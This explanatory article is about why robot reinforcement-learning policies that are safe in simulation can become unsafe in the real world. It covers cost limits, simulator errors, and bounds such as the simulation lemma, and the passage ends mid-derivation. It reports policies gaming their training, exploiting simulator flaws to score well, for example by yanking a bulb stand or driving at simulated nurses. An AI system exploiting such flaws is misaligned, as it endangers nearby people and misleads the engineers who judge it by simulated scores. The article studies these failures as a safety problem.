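# Moving reinforcement learning policies from the laboratory to the real world: how a mismatch with the target task creates safety risk

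## What changes when a policy leaves the laboratory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) describes four-legged robots that learned this way to cross rough ground, and drones that learned to beat human racing champions. Most training takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, but the trained agent then works elsewhere, such as on a road or in a warehouse or hospital. These settings never exactly match the one used for training. A robot with an acceptable collision rate in training can therefore collide far too often in use, even if no part is broken and nobody has tampered with it.

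### Reward, cost and the limit

At each step the agent is in some *state*, which describes the robot and its surroundings, including its position and speed and the locations of nearby obstacles. It takes an *action*, such as a command to the wheels. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that a given state and action lead to each possible next state. A *reward* scores the step. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025), like most of the field, calls the combination of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends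 only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

Nothing so far separates a slow delivery from one that knocks somebody over. A designer could subtract points for collisions, but then enough quick deliveries would pay for a collision. The usual alternative is a second signal, the *cost*, which marks unsafe events and has its own ceiling, the *cost limit*. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the resulting problem, a constrained Markov decision process, as follows:

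$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the cost limit. The symbol 𝔼 means the expected value, which is the average over all the runs that the policy, the dynamics and the possible starting states could produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

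"Safe" in this sense describes an average over runs. Suppose that a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and d is 0.05. Without discounting, a policy meets the limit if it collides once in every twenty runs. It also meets the limit if it has no collisions in 199 runs and ten in the two-hundredth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint applies to a whole run, so it tolerates a few unsafe actions along the way. Discounting also makes later collisions count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision two hundred steps into a run adds about 0.13 to the sum, while a collision at the start adds 1, even though both do the same harm.

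### Why the training happens elsewhere

Reinforcement learning requires many errors, which a simulator lets a policy make quickly and without physical harm. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri et al., November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. The team ran 2,048 copies of the simulated bedroom in parallel on one consumer graphics card and had a competent policy after about an hour. They also trained five comparison policies with a plainer reward. In the harder version of the task, one carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles, two flung the patient overhead and backwards, one spun the patient through a full circle, and only one completed the transfer. Nobody would run this comparison on real people, or even on an expensive mannequin.

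Besides speed, low cost and the freedom to crash, Aljalbout and colleagues mention repeatability as an advantage of simulation. A simulator can replay exactly the same scene for two competing methods, which is impossible in a real room. A laboratory is slower than a simulator but has real physics. It is still a controlled place, with level floors, soft obstacles and somebody standing by to stop the machine.

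A policy trains in a *source task*, which may be simulated or physical. People then use it in a *target task* in the real world. A *target-task mismatch* is any difference between the two tasks in dynamics, observations, starting situations, reward or cost.

### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

The makers of a waist-high delivery cart for medicines and linen might train it on a test floor that is dry, level and evenly lit, with foam blocks in fixed places. The policy learns to cross the floor quickly, and its collision rate stays under the limit. The makers then send the cart into a hospital corridor, where cleaners leave wet patches, porters park beds along the wall, and people walk, stop and turn round.

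The wet patches change the dynamics. Suppose a cart is moving at 1.5 metres per second. It needs about 0.2 metres to stop on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but nearly 0.6 metres where water has cut the coefficient to 0.2. A policy that starts braking 0.4 metres before an obstacle stops in time on the dry floor but hits the obstacle on the wet one. People also change the dynamics, because they are part of the robot's surroundings and, unlike a foam block, they move. Where a nurse will be standing a second from now is part of the next state.

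A policy's observations can change even when the physics does not. For example, a wet, polished floor reflects the ceiling lights. A laser scanner at ankle height detects the four thin legs of a bed but misses the frame above them, so the policy receives much the same input as it did from open floor.

The starting situations can also change. Every run on the test floor began from a marked square with a clear metre on all sides. In the hospital, the cart may have to set off from a gap between a bed and a lift door. Even if friction, sensors and destination were unchanged, the policy would have had little training from that position.

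The reward used in training may no longer match the task. For example, developers may have rewarded a hospital robot for reaching a painted square quickly, but ward staff need it to deliver medicines to the nurses' station and keep the doorway clear. Unless someone retrains the policy, the robot will keep doing what it learned to do under the old reward.

The cost function or the cost limit can also differ. On the test floor, hitting a foam block had a cost of 1 at any speed. A hospital would assign a much higher cost to hitting a patient than to brushing a linen trolley, and it might accept only one collision in ten thousand runs, where the limit on the test floor was one in twenty. A policy can become unsafe under a stricter limit even if its behaviour has not changed.

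Yang and colleagues, who mainly study agents that keep learning once the target task is known, prove that a policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task if three conditions hold. First, the robot has the same actions available in both tasks. Second, every state in the target task corresponds to a state in the source task from which the policy has the same expected future cost. Third, the target's cost limit is no lower than the source's. The policy's expected cost in the target task then equals its expected cost in the source task, which is within the source's limit and therefore within the target's.

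This argument fails in the hospital corridor because water on the floor makes the costs unequal and the stricter limit invalidates the last step. Starting situations matter because the proof bounds the cost for each state separately. If the policy met the limit only on average over easy starts, there is no guarantee for hard ones. The reward does not appear in the proof, so the guarantee still holds for a robot trained on the wrong goal, provided that the cost signal covers everything that could do harm, but the robot is useless to the ward.

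### Which part is the sim-to-real gap?

The *sim-to-real gap* is the part of the mismatch that comes from training in a simulator. The cart in the example never went through one. Its test floor had real friction, real motors and real sensors, and the corridor was different all the same. In 2024 Niu, Hu and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Cross-Domain Policy Transfer for Embodied Agents*, accordingly treated simulators and laboratories alike as "source domains". They sorted the differences into appearance, viewpoint, dynamics and morphology, the last meaning the shape of the robot's body. (A longer arm or an extra joint shows up as changed dynamics, and often as changed observations or actions too.)

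Even a perfect simulation of the test floor would contain no patients. Differences in starting situations, goals and cost limits come mostly from what the engineers chose to train for, so better simulated physics does not remove them. The simulation can also contribute to these differences. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often depend on information that a real robot lacks, such as an exact record of every contact, and the same can be true of costs.

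The word "gap" also has two uses in the literature. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap* between the simulated and real environments from the *performance gap* between a given policy's results in each. This distinction matters because a large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. A policy may tolerate errors in its simulator, and domain randomization, which trains a policy across many randomly varied simulations, aims to produce this tolerance.

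### Where simulators depart from the world

Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To stay fast, simulators approximate this with contact at single points, simplified friction laws, or small springs and dampers. In *PGDG* (2026), a project on two-armed robots that handle boxes, the simulated boxes were rigid, but the real ones were cardboard. Their surfaces gave way, their edges rounded, and slipping became the most common cause of failure.

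Sometimes the model is adequate but one of its parameters has the wrong value. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On tasks that involved a plastic bin, much of the trouble arose because the real bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place. One policy put an object into the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones.

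Actuators, the motors and the electronics that drive them, are another source of mismatch. Many simulators assume that a motor responds instantly, with force exactly proportional to the command. Real motors lag, gears have play, and a battery's voltage drops when the robot accelerates hardest. The manufacturer's software may also filter commands in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. Miller and colleagues simulated the bed-to-wheelchair robot with a textbook formula for joint torque, but the physical robot used a controller whose exact equation they did not know. The two diverged more as the joints moved faster, so the researchers played the motions at a third of the training rate.

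Delay would matter even with perfect motors. Da and colleagues observe that actions take effect instantly in most simulators, whereas mechanical parts respond late. Aljalbout and colleagues add that messages between a robot's components can arrive late or go missing. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery cart travels 15 centimetres if a tenth of a second passes between detecting a person and braking.

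A common shortcut in simulation is to add random noise of a fixed size to clean sensor readings. In a real depth camera, the noise grows with distance and varies with the surface, and whole patches of data go missing at the edges of objects. A policy trained only with fixed-size noise may fail when it has to rely on a real camera.

Aljalbout and colleagues list two further causes that bear directly on safety. Simulated people tend to follow preset paths with a few basic reactions. Real robots also carry protective devices that the simulator usually omits, such as virtual walls and automatic stops, so a policy may first encounter them after deployment. Miller and colleagues' robot halts if its balance point leaves a square 12 centimetres wide, and the team had to add that rule to the simulation before the policy could learn to stay within the limit.

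### Losing performance and losing safety

The wheelchair in the same project caused a different problem. The team had fixed the simulated chair to the floor, and training produced policies that pushed hard against it to help lower the patient into the seat. The simulation counted the task as done because the patient ended up seated, but a real chair would have tipped over. The team solved this by enlarging the chair's simulated outline so that the robot kept clear of it. In the real demonstration, which used a 15-kilogram mannequin, the robot only replayed motions recorded in simulation and did not react to what happened, and some runs failed.

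A policy can therefore become unsafe after transfer even if it still performs its task well. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that still places objects accurately after transfer but exceeds its force limits. Similarly, the delivery cart could arrive on time but clip two beds on the way.

Experiments with robot arms have since measured the difference. The policies in the next two studies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to shelve a cereal box and to pour water, then moved them to a real arm for twenty trials each. A policy trained without regard to damage completed the task in 70% of its trials, but completed it safely in only 5%. Typical accidents were toppling fragile objects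 and spilling water on a laptop. A second policy, trained only on demonstrations that caused no damage, completed the task in 75% of its trials and did so safely in 65%. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the two policies would have seemed about equal if judged by completion alone.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, tested whether simulation predicts such accidents. They ran each of three policies in four matched settings, thirty times per setting in simulation and thirty times on a real arm, which gave twelve pairs of results. Simulated success rates tracked the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. For safety violation rates, the correlation was 0.09, or practically none. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only roughly, and a human operator judged the real violations while an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones, so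 some of the disagreement may come from the measurement. Even so, the result gives little support for using simulated violation rates to predict real ones.

A robot can also stay within its safety limits but perform its task less well. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot with an added safety filter handed small objects to volunteers and kept the contact force below 10 newtons, as intended. Its positioning was less exact, and some volunteers adjusted by hand to complete the pickup. Taken alone, a low violation rate can mislead as badly as a high success rate, because a robot that doesn't move also avoids collisions. Peng and colleagues tested several general-purpose models without further training and found them "safe" in about 78 to 83% of runs, but the models completed almost no tasks. In at least half of those safe runs, the arm never touched an object it was supposed to handle.

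Each of these figures also depends on what somebody decided to count as harm. Balaji and colleagues point out that most simulators do not calculate damage at all. Kim and colleagues define safety broadly, to include injury, damage, broken constraints and situations from which the robot cannot recover, but a cost signal covers only what its designers thought to include. The cart's cost signal counted contacts with foam, so it would not have registered a patient who stepped back from the cart in alarm and fell, whatever value of d was chosen.

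## Why can a policy that was safe in training become unsafe?

A policy trained in a simulator tends to meet more bad surprises than good ones in the real world, even though some of the simulator's errors make the real task look easier than it is and others make it look harder. This is largely because of how training selects a policy.

### Training favours the simulator's mistakes

Suppose that ten routes across a hospital ward are equally good in reality, but a simulator is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by 10%, at random. Training picks the route with the highest simulated score, which will be an overrated one unless the simulator underrates all ten, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Selection therefore favors overrated routes even though the simulator's errors are unbiased. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten possibilities, so it is good at finding behavior that a simulator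 overrates. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well simply by exploiting such inaccuracies, and that it may then endanger the robot and anyone nearby.

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) shows, with an example of only five states, that the best policy in simulation can be useless in reality. The shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a trap, a state from which the real robot cannot escape. This shortcut takes two steps, while the safe path passes through two other states and takes three. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 in simulation and the safe path 0.81, so training settles on the shortcut. In reality the shortcut earns nothing, while the safe path would still have earned 0.81. Only one of the simulator's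 transitions is wrong, but longer training does not help, because a more thorough search finds the shortcut more reliably.

The same team saw this happen on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. For each of eight tasks, such as pinching a cube or screwing in a light bulb, they began with a *base policy* that had learned by imitating human demonstrations on the real robot. The base policies succeeded in 37.8% of real trials on average. The team then trained them further in simulation with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting policies succeeded in 61.8% of simulated trials but only 17.8% of real ones, less than half the base policies' rate in real trials. The simulated trials varied conditions so widely that the base policies succeeded in only 1.8% of them, so harder real trials do not explain the drop from simulation to reality.

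Some of the new behaviour was dangerous. In the light-bulb task, the hand twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. That policy had succeeded in 99.8% of simulated trials but succeeded in only 37.5% of real ones. In a task where it pushed a ball into a goal, the hand struck the table hard and trapped the ball in a way that only the simulated contact physics allowed. Navigation agents have similarly learned in simulation to slide along walls that would stop a real robot.

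### Choosing among actions the robot already has

Yu and colleagues' remedy, SCORE, restricts what training in simulation can change. The base policy is a network that turns an observation and a set of random numbers into an action. SCORE leaves this network unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy to choose the numbers instead. Training in simulation can then make the base policy's fast or precise actions more frequent, but it has much less freedom to add actions outside the base policy's *support*, the set of actions that policy could choose in a given situation, however rarely. The main version also adds a small correction to each action, because handling objects with fingers requires precision.

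An older approach penalises a policy for departing from the base policy's behaviour, but some of that behaviour is slow and clumsy. In a test of five penalty strengths on the cube task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy, and a very strong one preserved the base policy's failures. The best setting reached 60% success on the real robot, compared with 100% for SCORE.

Across all eight tasks, SCORE succeeded in 89.9% of real trials, compared with 59.5% for the best rival method. The stricter version, without the added corrections, reached 79.2%. The figures for single tasks are rough because each task had between 8 and 24 real trials, but the overall difference is large.

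However, these are success rates, and the team did not measure accidents separately. Their proof that the method finds the best policy within the support also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality does, provided that those policies visit only situations that can really occur. The second is that no new mixture of the base policy's actions leads to an impossible situation. The second assumption can fail even if each action is harmless, because a new sequence of familiar actions can lead to an unfamiliar situation.

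The formal definition of support is also loose. A bell curve gives every action at least a tiny probability, so a rule that permits any action with a nonzero probability would exclude nothing. Any protection comes from how the trained network turns numbers into actions in practice. The robot is also limited to motions the base policy can already produce. A base policy that had learned to grasp cups could not learn to pinch a carrot, because it had no pinching motion to select.

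### Spending the whole cost limit

A constrained policy can also be fragile because training pushes it towards its cost limit, even if it exploits no flaws in the simulator. When moving faster earns more reward but raises the risk of collision, a policy that stays below the limit gives up reward. Suppose the limit is 5 and the policy settles at a simulated cost of 4.9. If the real cost is 20% higher, it is 5.88, which exceeds the limit. A slower policy with a simulated cost of 4 would have a real cost of 4.8, which is still within the limit.

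*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that an error much smaller than 20% can make a policy unsafe. Its example has a starting state and two possible destinations. One destination gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, and the other gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the rewarding destination has a total cost of 9. Suppose that in simulation a bold action leads there 51% of the time and a cautious action 50% of the time, for expected costs of 4.59 and 4.50. If the limit is 4.59, training chooses the bold action, which has the higher expected reward and just meets the limit. If both probabilities are one percentage point higher in reality, the bold action costs 4.68 and breaks the limit, while the cautious one costs 4.59 and would have been safe. The argument works for any error above zero, although in this example a tiny error produces only a tiny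 violation.

Larger violations occur on real machines. As and colleagues used domain randomization to train policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met their cost limits in simulation but far exceeded them in reality. The researchers ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the legged robot.

Not every policy ends up at its limit. If the safest route is also the fastest, taking risks earns the policy no extra reward. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, chose limits that would restrict the policies in their experiments. One simulated robot earned reward for running forwards and incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeded 3.21 metres per second, so it could earn more reward by speeding for as many steps as the limit allowed.

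An obvious precaution is to train the policy against a stricter cost limit than the real one. Tangri and Calliess call the difference between the two limits the *simulation margin*. A policy trained to a limit of 4 for a real limit of 5 has a margin of 1, and it stays safe as long as the mismatch adds less than 1 to its cost. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) contains a theorem without such a margin, in which the real cost is at most the training limit plus an amount proportional to the mismatch. Any mismatch puts this bound above the limit, so the theorem can't guarantee that the policy stays within it.

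Engineers use safety margins to allow for differences between simulation and real hardware. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), robotic grippers handled a component whose handles could tear or crush. Limiting the grippers' movement to 2 centimetres kept the force below 30 newtons in simulation, but the real hardware differed in structure from the model, so the same limit could still lead to excessive squeezing. The team reduced the limit to 1.5 and then 1 centimetre, trained for another 200,000 steps at each setting, and reported no mechanical damage on the real system.

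*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a larger test. It used a wheeled robot trained to limit the average penalty in its worst runs, instead of the average over all runs, which makes the policy more cautious. Over 500 real trials, the robot's success rate was 90.0%, down from 98.3% in simulation, because of sensor noise and motor delays. Its safety rate was almost the same, at 99.2% in the real trials and 99.1% in simulation. Caution seems to be why the mismatch reduced the robot's success but not its safety. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials are weak evidence of how much a safety margin would help in a different building.

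### Drifting into unfamiliar states

A neural network returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. Training adjusted the network's outputs for the states that occurred but did not check its outputs for other states.

On the test floor, the delivery cart might keep about 30 centimetres from the wall and, by the end of training, almost never come within 15. In the hospital, it slides on a wet patch to within 5 centimetres. The same network still steers it, but no reward or cost has ever tested the network's behaviour at that distance. If the network steers the cart closer to the wall, the next input is even less familiar. A policy's errors can thus carry it further from the states it handles well, and the total error can grow with the length of the task. Kim and colleagues describe a delayed version of this problem in robots that carry out long sequences of steps.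 An early misreading can remain hidden while each step looks fine, then cause a physical failure when the robot touches an object much later.

Reinforcement learning offers some protection against a policy being unable to recover from mistakes, because an untrained policy makes so many that it visits plenty of bad states. This protection fades as the policy improves. Yu and colleagues noticed that once their simulated robot could grasp reliably at the first attempt, it rarely failed and began to lose its ability to recover. They therefore shifted the object at random moments after the hand had touched it. A policy trained without these artificial failures was noticeably worse at dealing with misses and knocks, but its real-world success rate was still 95%, compared with 100% for the policy trained with them, because most attempts needed no recovery.

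In one experiment, two versions of a base policy learned from the same 70 good demonstrations of pinching a cube. One version also got 40 more good grasps, while the other got 40 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed, dropped or disturbed the cube and then tried again. The two base policies did equally well. After further training in simulation, the version that had learned from mistakes succeeded in 100% of real trials and the other in 40%.

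### Hazards that training left out

The cart has never encountered a person on the test floor. Two policies could behave identically around foam blocks even if only one of them would slow down for people. Both would receive the same reward and penalties on the test floor, so training would not favor the careful one. If the careful policy were also slightly more hesitant in general, training would favor the other.

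Yu and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulated arm that reaches for a light bulb. In reality a barrier stands in the way, but the simulator does not include it. A policy that learned from real demonstrations takes a slow route around the barrier. In the simulator this detour only adds time, so unrestricted training there replaces it with a straight line, which is safe in simulation but would hit the barrier in reality.

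Adding people to a simulator solves this only if they behave like real people. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about human behaviour. For example, if simulated nurses always step aside, the quickest way for a robot to clear a corridor is to drive straight at them. This does no harm in simulation, but the robot could hit a real nurse who stands still.

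Rare hazards can be missing from training even when the simulator can produce them. An event that occurs once in a million runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 training runs. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that agents should keep learning after deployment, warns that an agent may treat such events as impossible. Even if the event did appear once, it would hardly change the average cost in training, so the policy might learn little from it.

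### Crashes that cost nothing

Failures in simulation do no physical damage. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained on up to 4,096 simulated robots at once, and none needed repairs. This is an advantage, but it also removes a warning. If a policy pounds the table with an expensive real hand, a finger soon breaks, and the engineers know to add a penalty for hard impacts.

The researchers' reward for the ball-pushing task was 10 points for getting the ball into the goal. Small penalties discouraged fast joint movements and abrupt changes of action, but no term covered hitting the table. The researchers kept the rewards simple to show that SCORE needs little manual design, and the simple reward worked fairly well with SCORE. Without SCORE's restriction, the policy was free to use any impact that helped. One of the comparison policies dragged its fingers across the real table and damaged the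 smallest finger.

Ending the run after a crash can be too weak a penalty to make a policy safe. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a crash ends the run with no reward. A careful route takes 40 steps and never crashes, so its expected value is 0.67. A hasty route takes 30 steps and is worth 0.74 if it succeeds. With a 5% crash rate, its expected value is still 0.70, so training favors it, and a designer who looked only at the reward would see an improvement. The careful route has the higher expected value only when the hasty one crashes in nearly one run in ten.

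### Would a better simulator remove the problem?

The mismatch between training and the target task is, in principle, a reason to build better simulators, since a policy that stayed within its safety limit in an exact copy of the target task would also do so in the real one.

More accurate simulated physics helps policies that operate close to their cost limit. If the error in the earlier example falls from 20% to 2%, a simulated cost of 4.9 becomes a real cost of 4.998, just inside the limit of 5. The benefit is less predictable where training exploits errors, because it can exploit even a single error that makes a behaviour look better than it is. Engineers can correct the errors they know about, but training may still find one they don't. Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect fidelity computationally infeasible for realistic robots. Some processes, such as turbulent air, are so sensitive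 to their starting conditions that even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run. Hardware also changes, since a battery's behaviour depends on its temperature, age and past use, and joints loosen with wear.

If the simulator's physics were more accurate, the policy would drift into unfamiliar states less often, leaving its usual states about as rarely as it did in training. It would still drift sometimes, because rare states would remain rare in training unless someone deliberately made them more frequent.

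A perfect physics engine would do little about missing hazards or unpenalized crashes, because both result from what the designers chose to include. It could calculate exactly how hard a robot's hand hits a table, but the policy would still hit the table if doing so helped with the task and brought no penalty. The engine also would not ensure that the policy had learned the goal its designers intended.

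Even a simulation that copied the hospital exactly would go out of date. Behdin and colleagues note that after deployment, equipment ages, priorities and safety rules change, and an agent's own actions alter its surroundings. Staff who discover that the cart always stops for them may start stepping in front of it, which they did not do when the designers built the simulation. The paper proposes that agents keep learning after deployment, in settings where they still receive a reward signal. Its main examples of success are Lyft's matching of drivers with passengers and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, where a poor choice usually means a slow pickup or a rejected suggestion. A cart learning about a new hazard in a working hospital could injure somebody in the process.

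## How much risk can a small mismatch add?

A tiny error at each step can add a lot of expected harm, because a run has many steps and the harm from one bad step can last for the rest of the run. The standard limit on the total is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how accurate an agent's model of an unknown environment must be before the agent can plan with it. Their agent built its model by trying actions, but a simulator is also a model, so the same reasoning applies.

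### Measuring the mismatch

For a given state and action, the simulator assigns a probability to each possible next state, and so does the real world. The *total variation distance* between these two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,\tilde P)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|P(s')-\tilde P(s')\right|$$

P stands for the real probabilities, P̃ for the simulated ones and s′ for a possible next state. Suppose that a delivery cart told to brake stops 95% of the time and slides 5% in simulation, but stops 90% and slides 10% in reality. Each probability differs by 0.05, so the distance, which is half the sum of the differences, is 0.05. Halving the sum avoids counting the same 5% twice, once as fewer stops and once as more slides. The distance is 0 when the probabilities agree exactly and 1 when no next state is possible in both simulation and reality.

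### From one step to a whole run

Let c_max be the highest possible cost of a single step. A run with that cost at every step has a discounted total of c_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1−γ), which is the highest total any run can have. If the simulator and reality differ by a distance ε at one step, a share ε of the probability goes to the wrong next states. Each wrong state changes the future cost by at most c_max/(1−γ), so the error at that step changes the expected future cost by at most ε × c_max/(1−γ).

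The errors can be added up by comparing runs that follow the simulator for the first k transitions and the real dynamics after that. The run is entirely real when k is 0 and becomes entirely simulated as k grows. Raising k by one replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected total cost by at most γ^(k+1) × ε × c_max/(1−γ). The factor γ^(k+1) discounts the consequences, which arrive k+1 steps into the run. Summing over every k produces the series 1 + γ + γ² + … again, which contributes a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

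A difference in starting states occurs only once per run, so it needs only one such factor. Tangri and Calliess write the full bound as follows:

$$\left|J_C-\tilde J_C\right|\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

J_C and J̃_C are the expected costs of the same policy in reality and in simulation. ε₀ is the total variation distance between the real and simulated starting states, and ε_T is the average distance between the real and simulated next states.

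The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because many steps can go wrong and each can do harm for a long time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, and notes that the bound grows with its square. Tangri and Calliess assume that the simulator has the right cost function. If it doesn't, the resulting error is multiplied by 1/(1−γ) only once, because a misjudged cost affects only the step where it occurs. With γ at 0.99, misjudging the cost by 0.001 per step adds at most 0.1, while a distance of 0.001 in the dynamics can add up to 9.9.

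The average in ε_T covers the states the policy visits in simulation and gives more weight to early steps. Two policies trained in the same simulator can therefore have different values of ε_T. Because training favours policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes, a simulator that is accurate across most of a hospital ward can still have a large ε_T for the policy its makers want to use.

### A fall that the simulator leaves out

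Suppose a walking robot never falls in simulation, but in reality has a 0.1% chance of falling at each time step. It cannot get up, and every time step it spends lying on the ground has a cost of 1. If γ is 0.99 and the starting states do not differ, the bound is 100 × 0.99 × 0.001/0.01, or 9.9.

The robot is still standing after t steps with probability 0.999^t, so its expected discounted time upright is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91.0. The whole run has a discounted length of 100, so the expected cost of lying on the ground is about 9.0, compared with zero in simulation. If the cost limit were 5, this policy would meet it in simulation but exceed it by about 4 in reality.

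Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, used a two-state example with the same structure to prove that their improved bound is the best possible. They found that the classical bound is too high because of how it adds up errors. Here, it adds another 0.1% at every step, although a robot that has already fallen cannot fall again, so over a long run the total probability exceeds 100%. For a policy with no cost in simulation, their bound equals the exact cost of the irreversible fall, so the last column below shows both.

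| Discount factor γ | Chance of a fall per step | Highest possible cost | Classical bound | Exact added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 499.7 |

The classical bound is nearly exact for small mismatches. At a mismatch of 2% per step, it exceeds the highest possible cost of a run and is therefore uninformative, although the actual risk is also very large by then.

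The added cost depends heavily on whether the robot can recover. If it got up after one step on the ground, the same 0.1% chance would add only about 0.1 to the expected cost, a hundredth of the bound. Total variation distance can be the same for a stumble and a permanent fall, so the bound has to allow for the permanent one.

A 0.1% chance of falling at each step also adds up quickly. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and the robot has a 63% chance of falling in that time.

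The bound also shows how accurate a simulator must be for a given simulation margin, which is the difference between the training limit and the real one. For a margin of 1, with γ at 0.99 and c_max at 1, ε_T must stay below about 0.0001, or one step in ten thousand. A 1% difference in starting states would use up the whole margin by itself. These are worst-case requirements. Tangri and Calliess note that the gap reduces the room below the limit only when the simulator is optimistic, so a pessimistic simulator needs no margin.

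### Why engineers can seldom calculate it

Calculating ε_T requires knowing the real dynamics, and engineers who knew them would put them in the simulator, removing the mismatch. Engineers can estimate the dynamics from real data, but in Kearns and Singh's proof, the number of visits needed to each state grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the permitted error takes sixteen times as many visits. The number of visits also grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states.

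Checking for a single kind of accident takes less data, but still a lot. If the chance of a fall is the same at every step, the robot must take about 3,000 real steps without falling before its makers can be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. During those steps, the robot runs the policy whose safety is in doubt. Tangri and Calliess use the bound only to show how simulator quality affects the amount of real data their deployment test needs, not to approve policies.

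The problem is worse when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that a state and an action lead to exactly one next state. Suppose a simulator predicts that the cart will move 15.0 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and the real cart moves 15.1. The simulator gives the real cart's position a probability of 0, when its true probability is 1, so the total variation distance is 1. A much larger error would give the same distance. If this mismatch occurs at every step, the classical bound is 9,900, although no run's total can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is 99, which is hardly more useful because it is so close to that maximum.

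Adding randomness to both worlds helps less than one might hope. If each position varied around its average with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the two bell curves would overlap almost completely and the distance would fall to about 0.04, but the classical bound would still be about 395.

A measure that accounts for the distance between predictions avoids this. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one prediction into the other, so a one-millimetre error counts as one millimetre. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound for deterministic dynamics that is proportional to the size of the prediction error, and SPiDR, by As and colleagues, is built on a Wasserstein bound. This approach assumes that the future cost changes gradually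 from one state to the next. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) calls this kind of assumption indispensable, because without it a small error in the state could change the future value by a large amount. A safety bound matters most where such jumps occur, as at the top of a staircase, where a cart that stops a millimetre short of tipping has a very different future from one that stops a millimetre later.

### When the policy estimates what it cannot see

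A robot can reduce some mismatches by measuring them after it arrives. Han and Feng, in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a network that reads a batch of recent transitions and estimates a short list of numbers, z, which stands for hidden properties such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction. The policy takes z as an extra input. They prove that its expected cost is at most

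$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\mathrm{real}})$$

where d is the cost limit used in training and N_real is the number of real transitions that the network has read.

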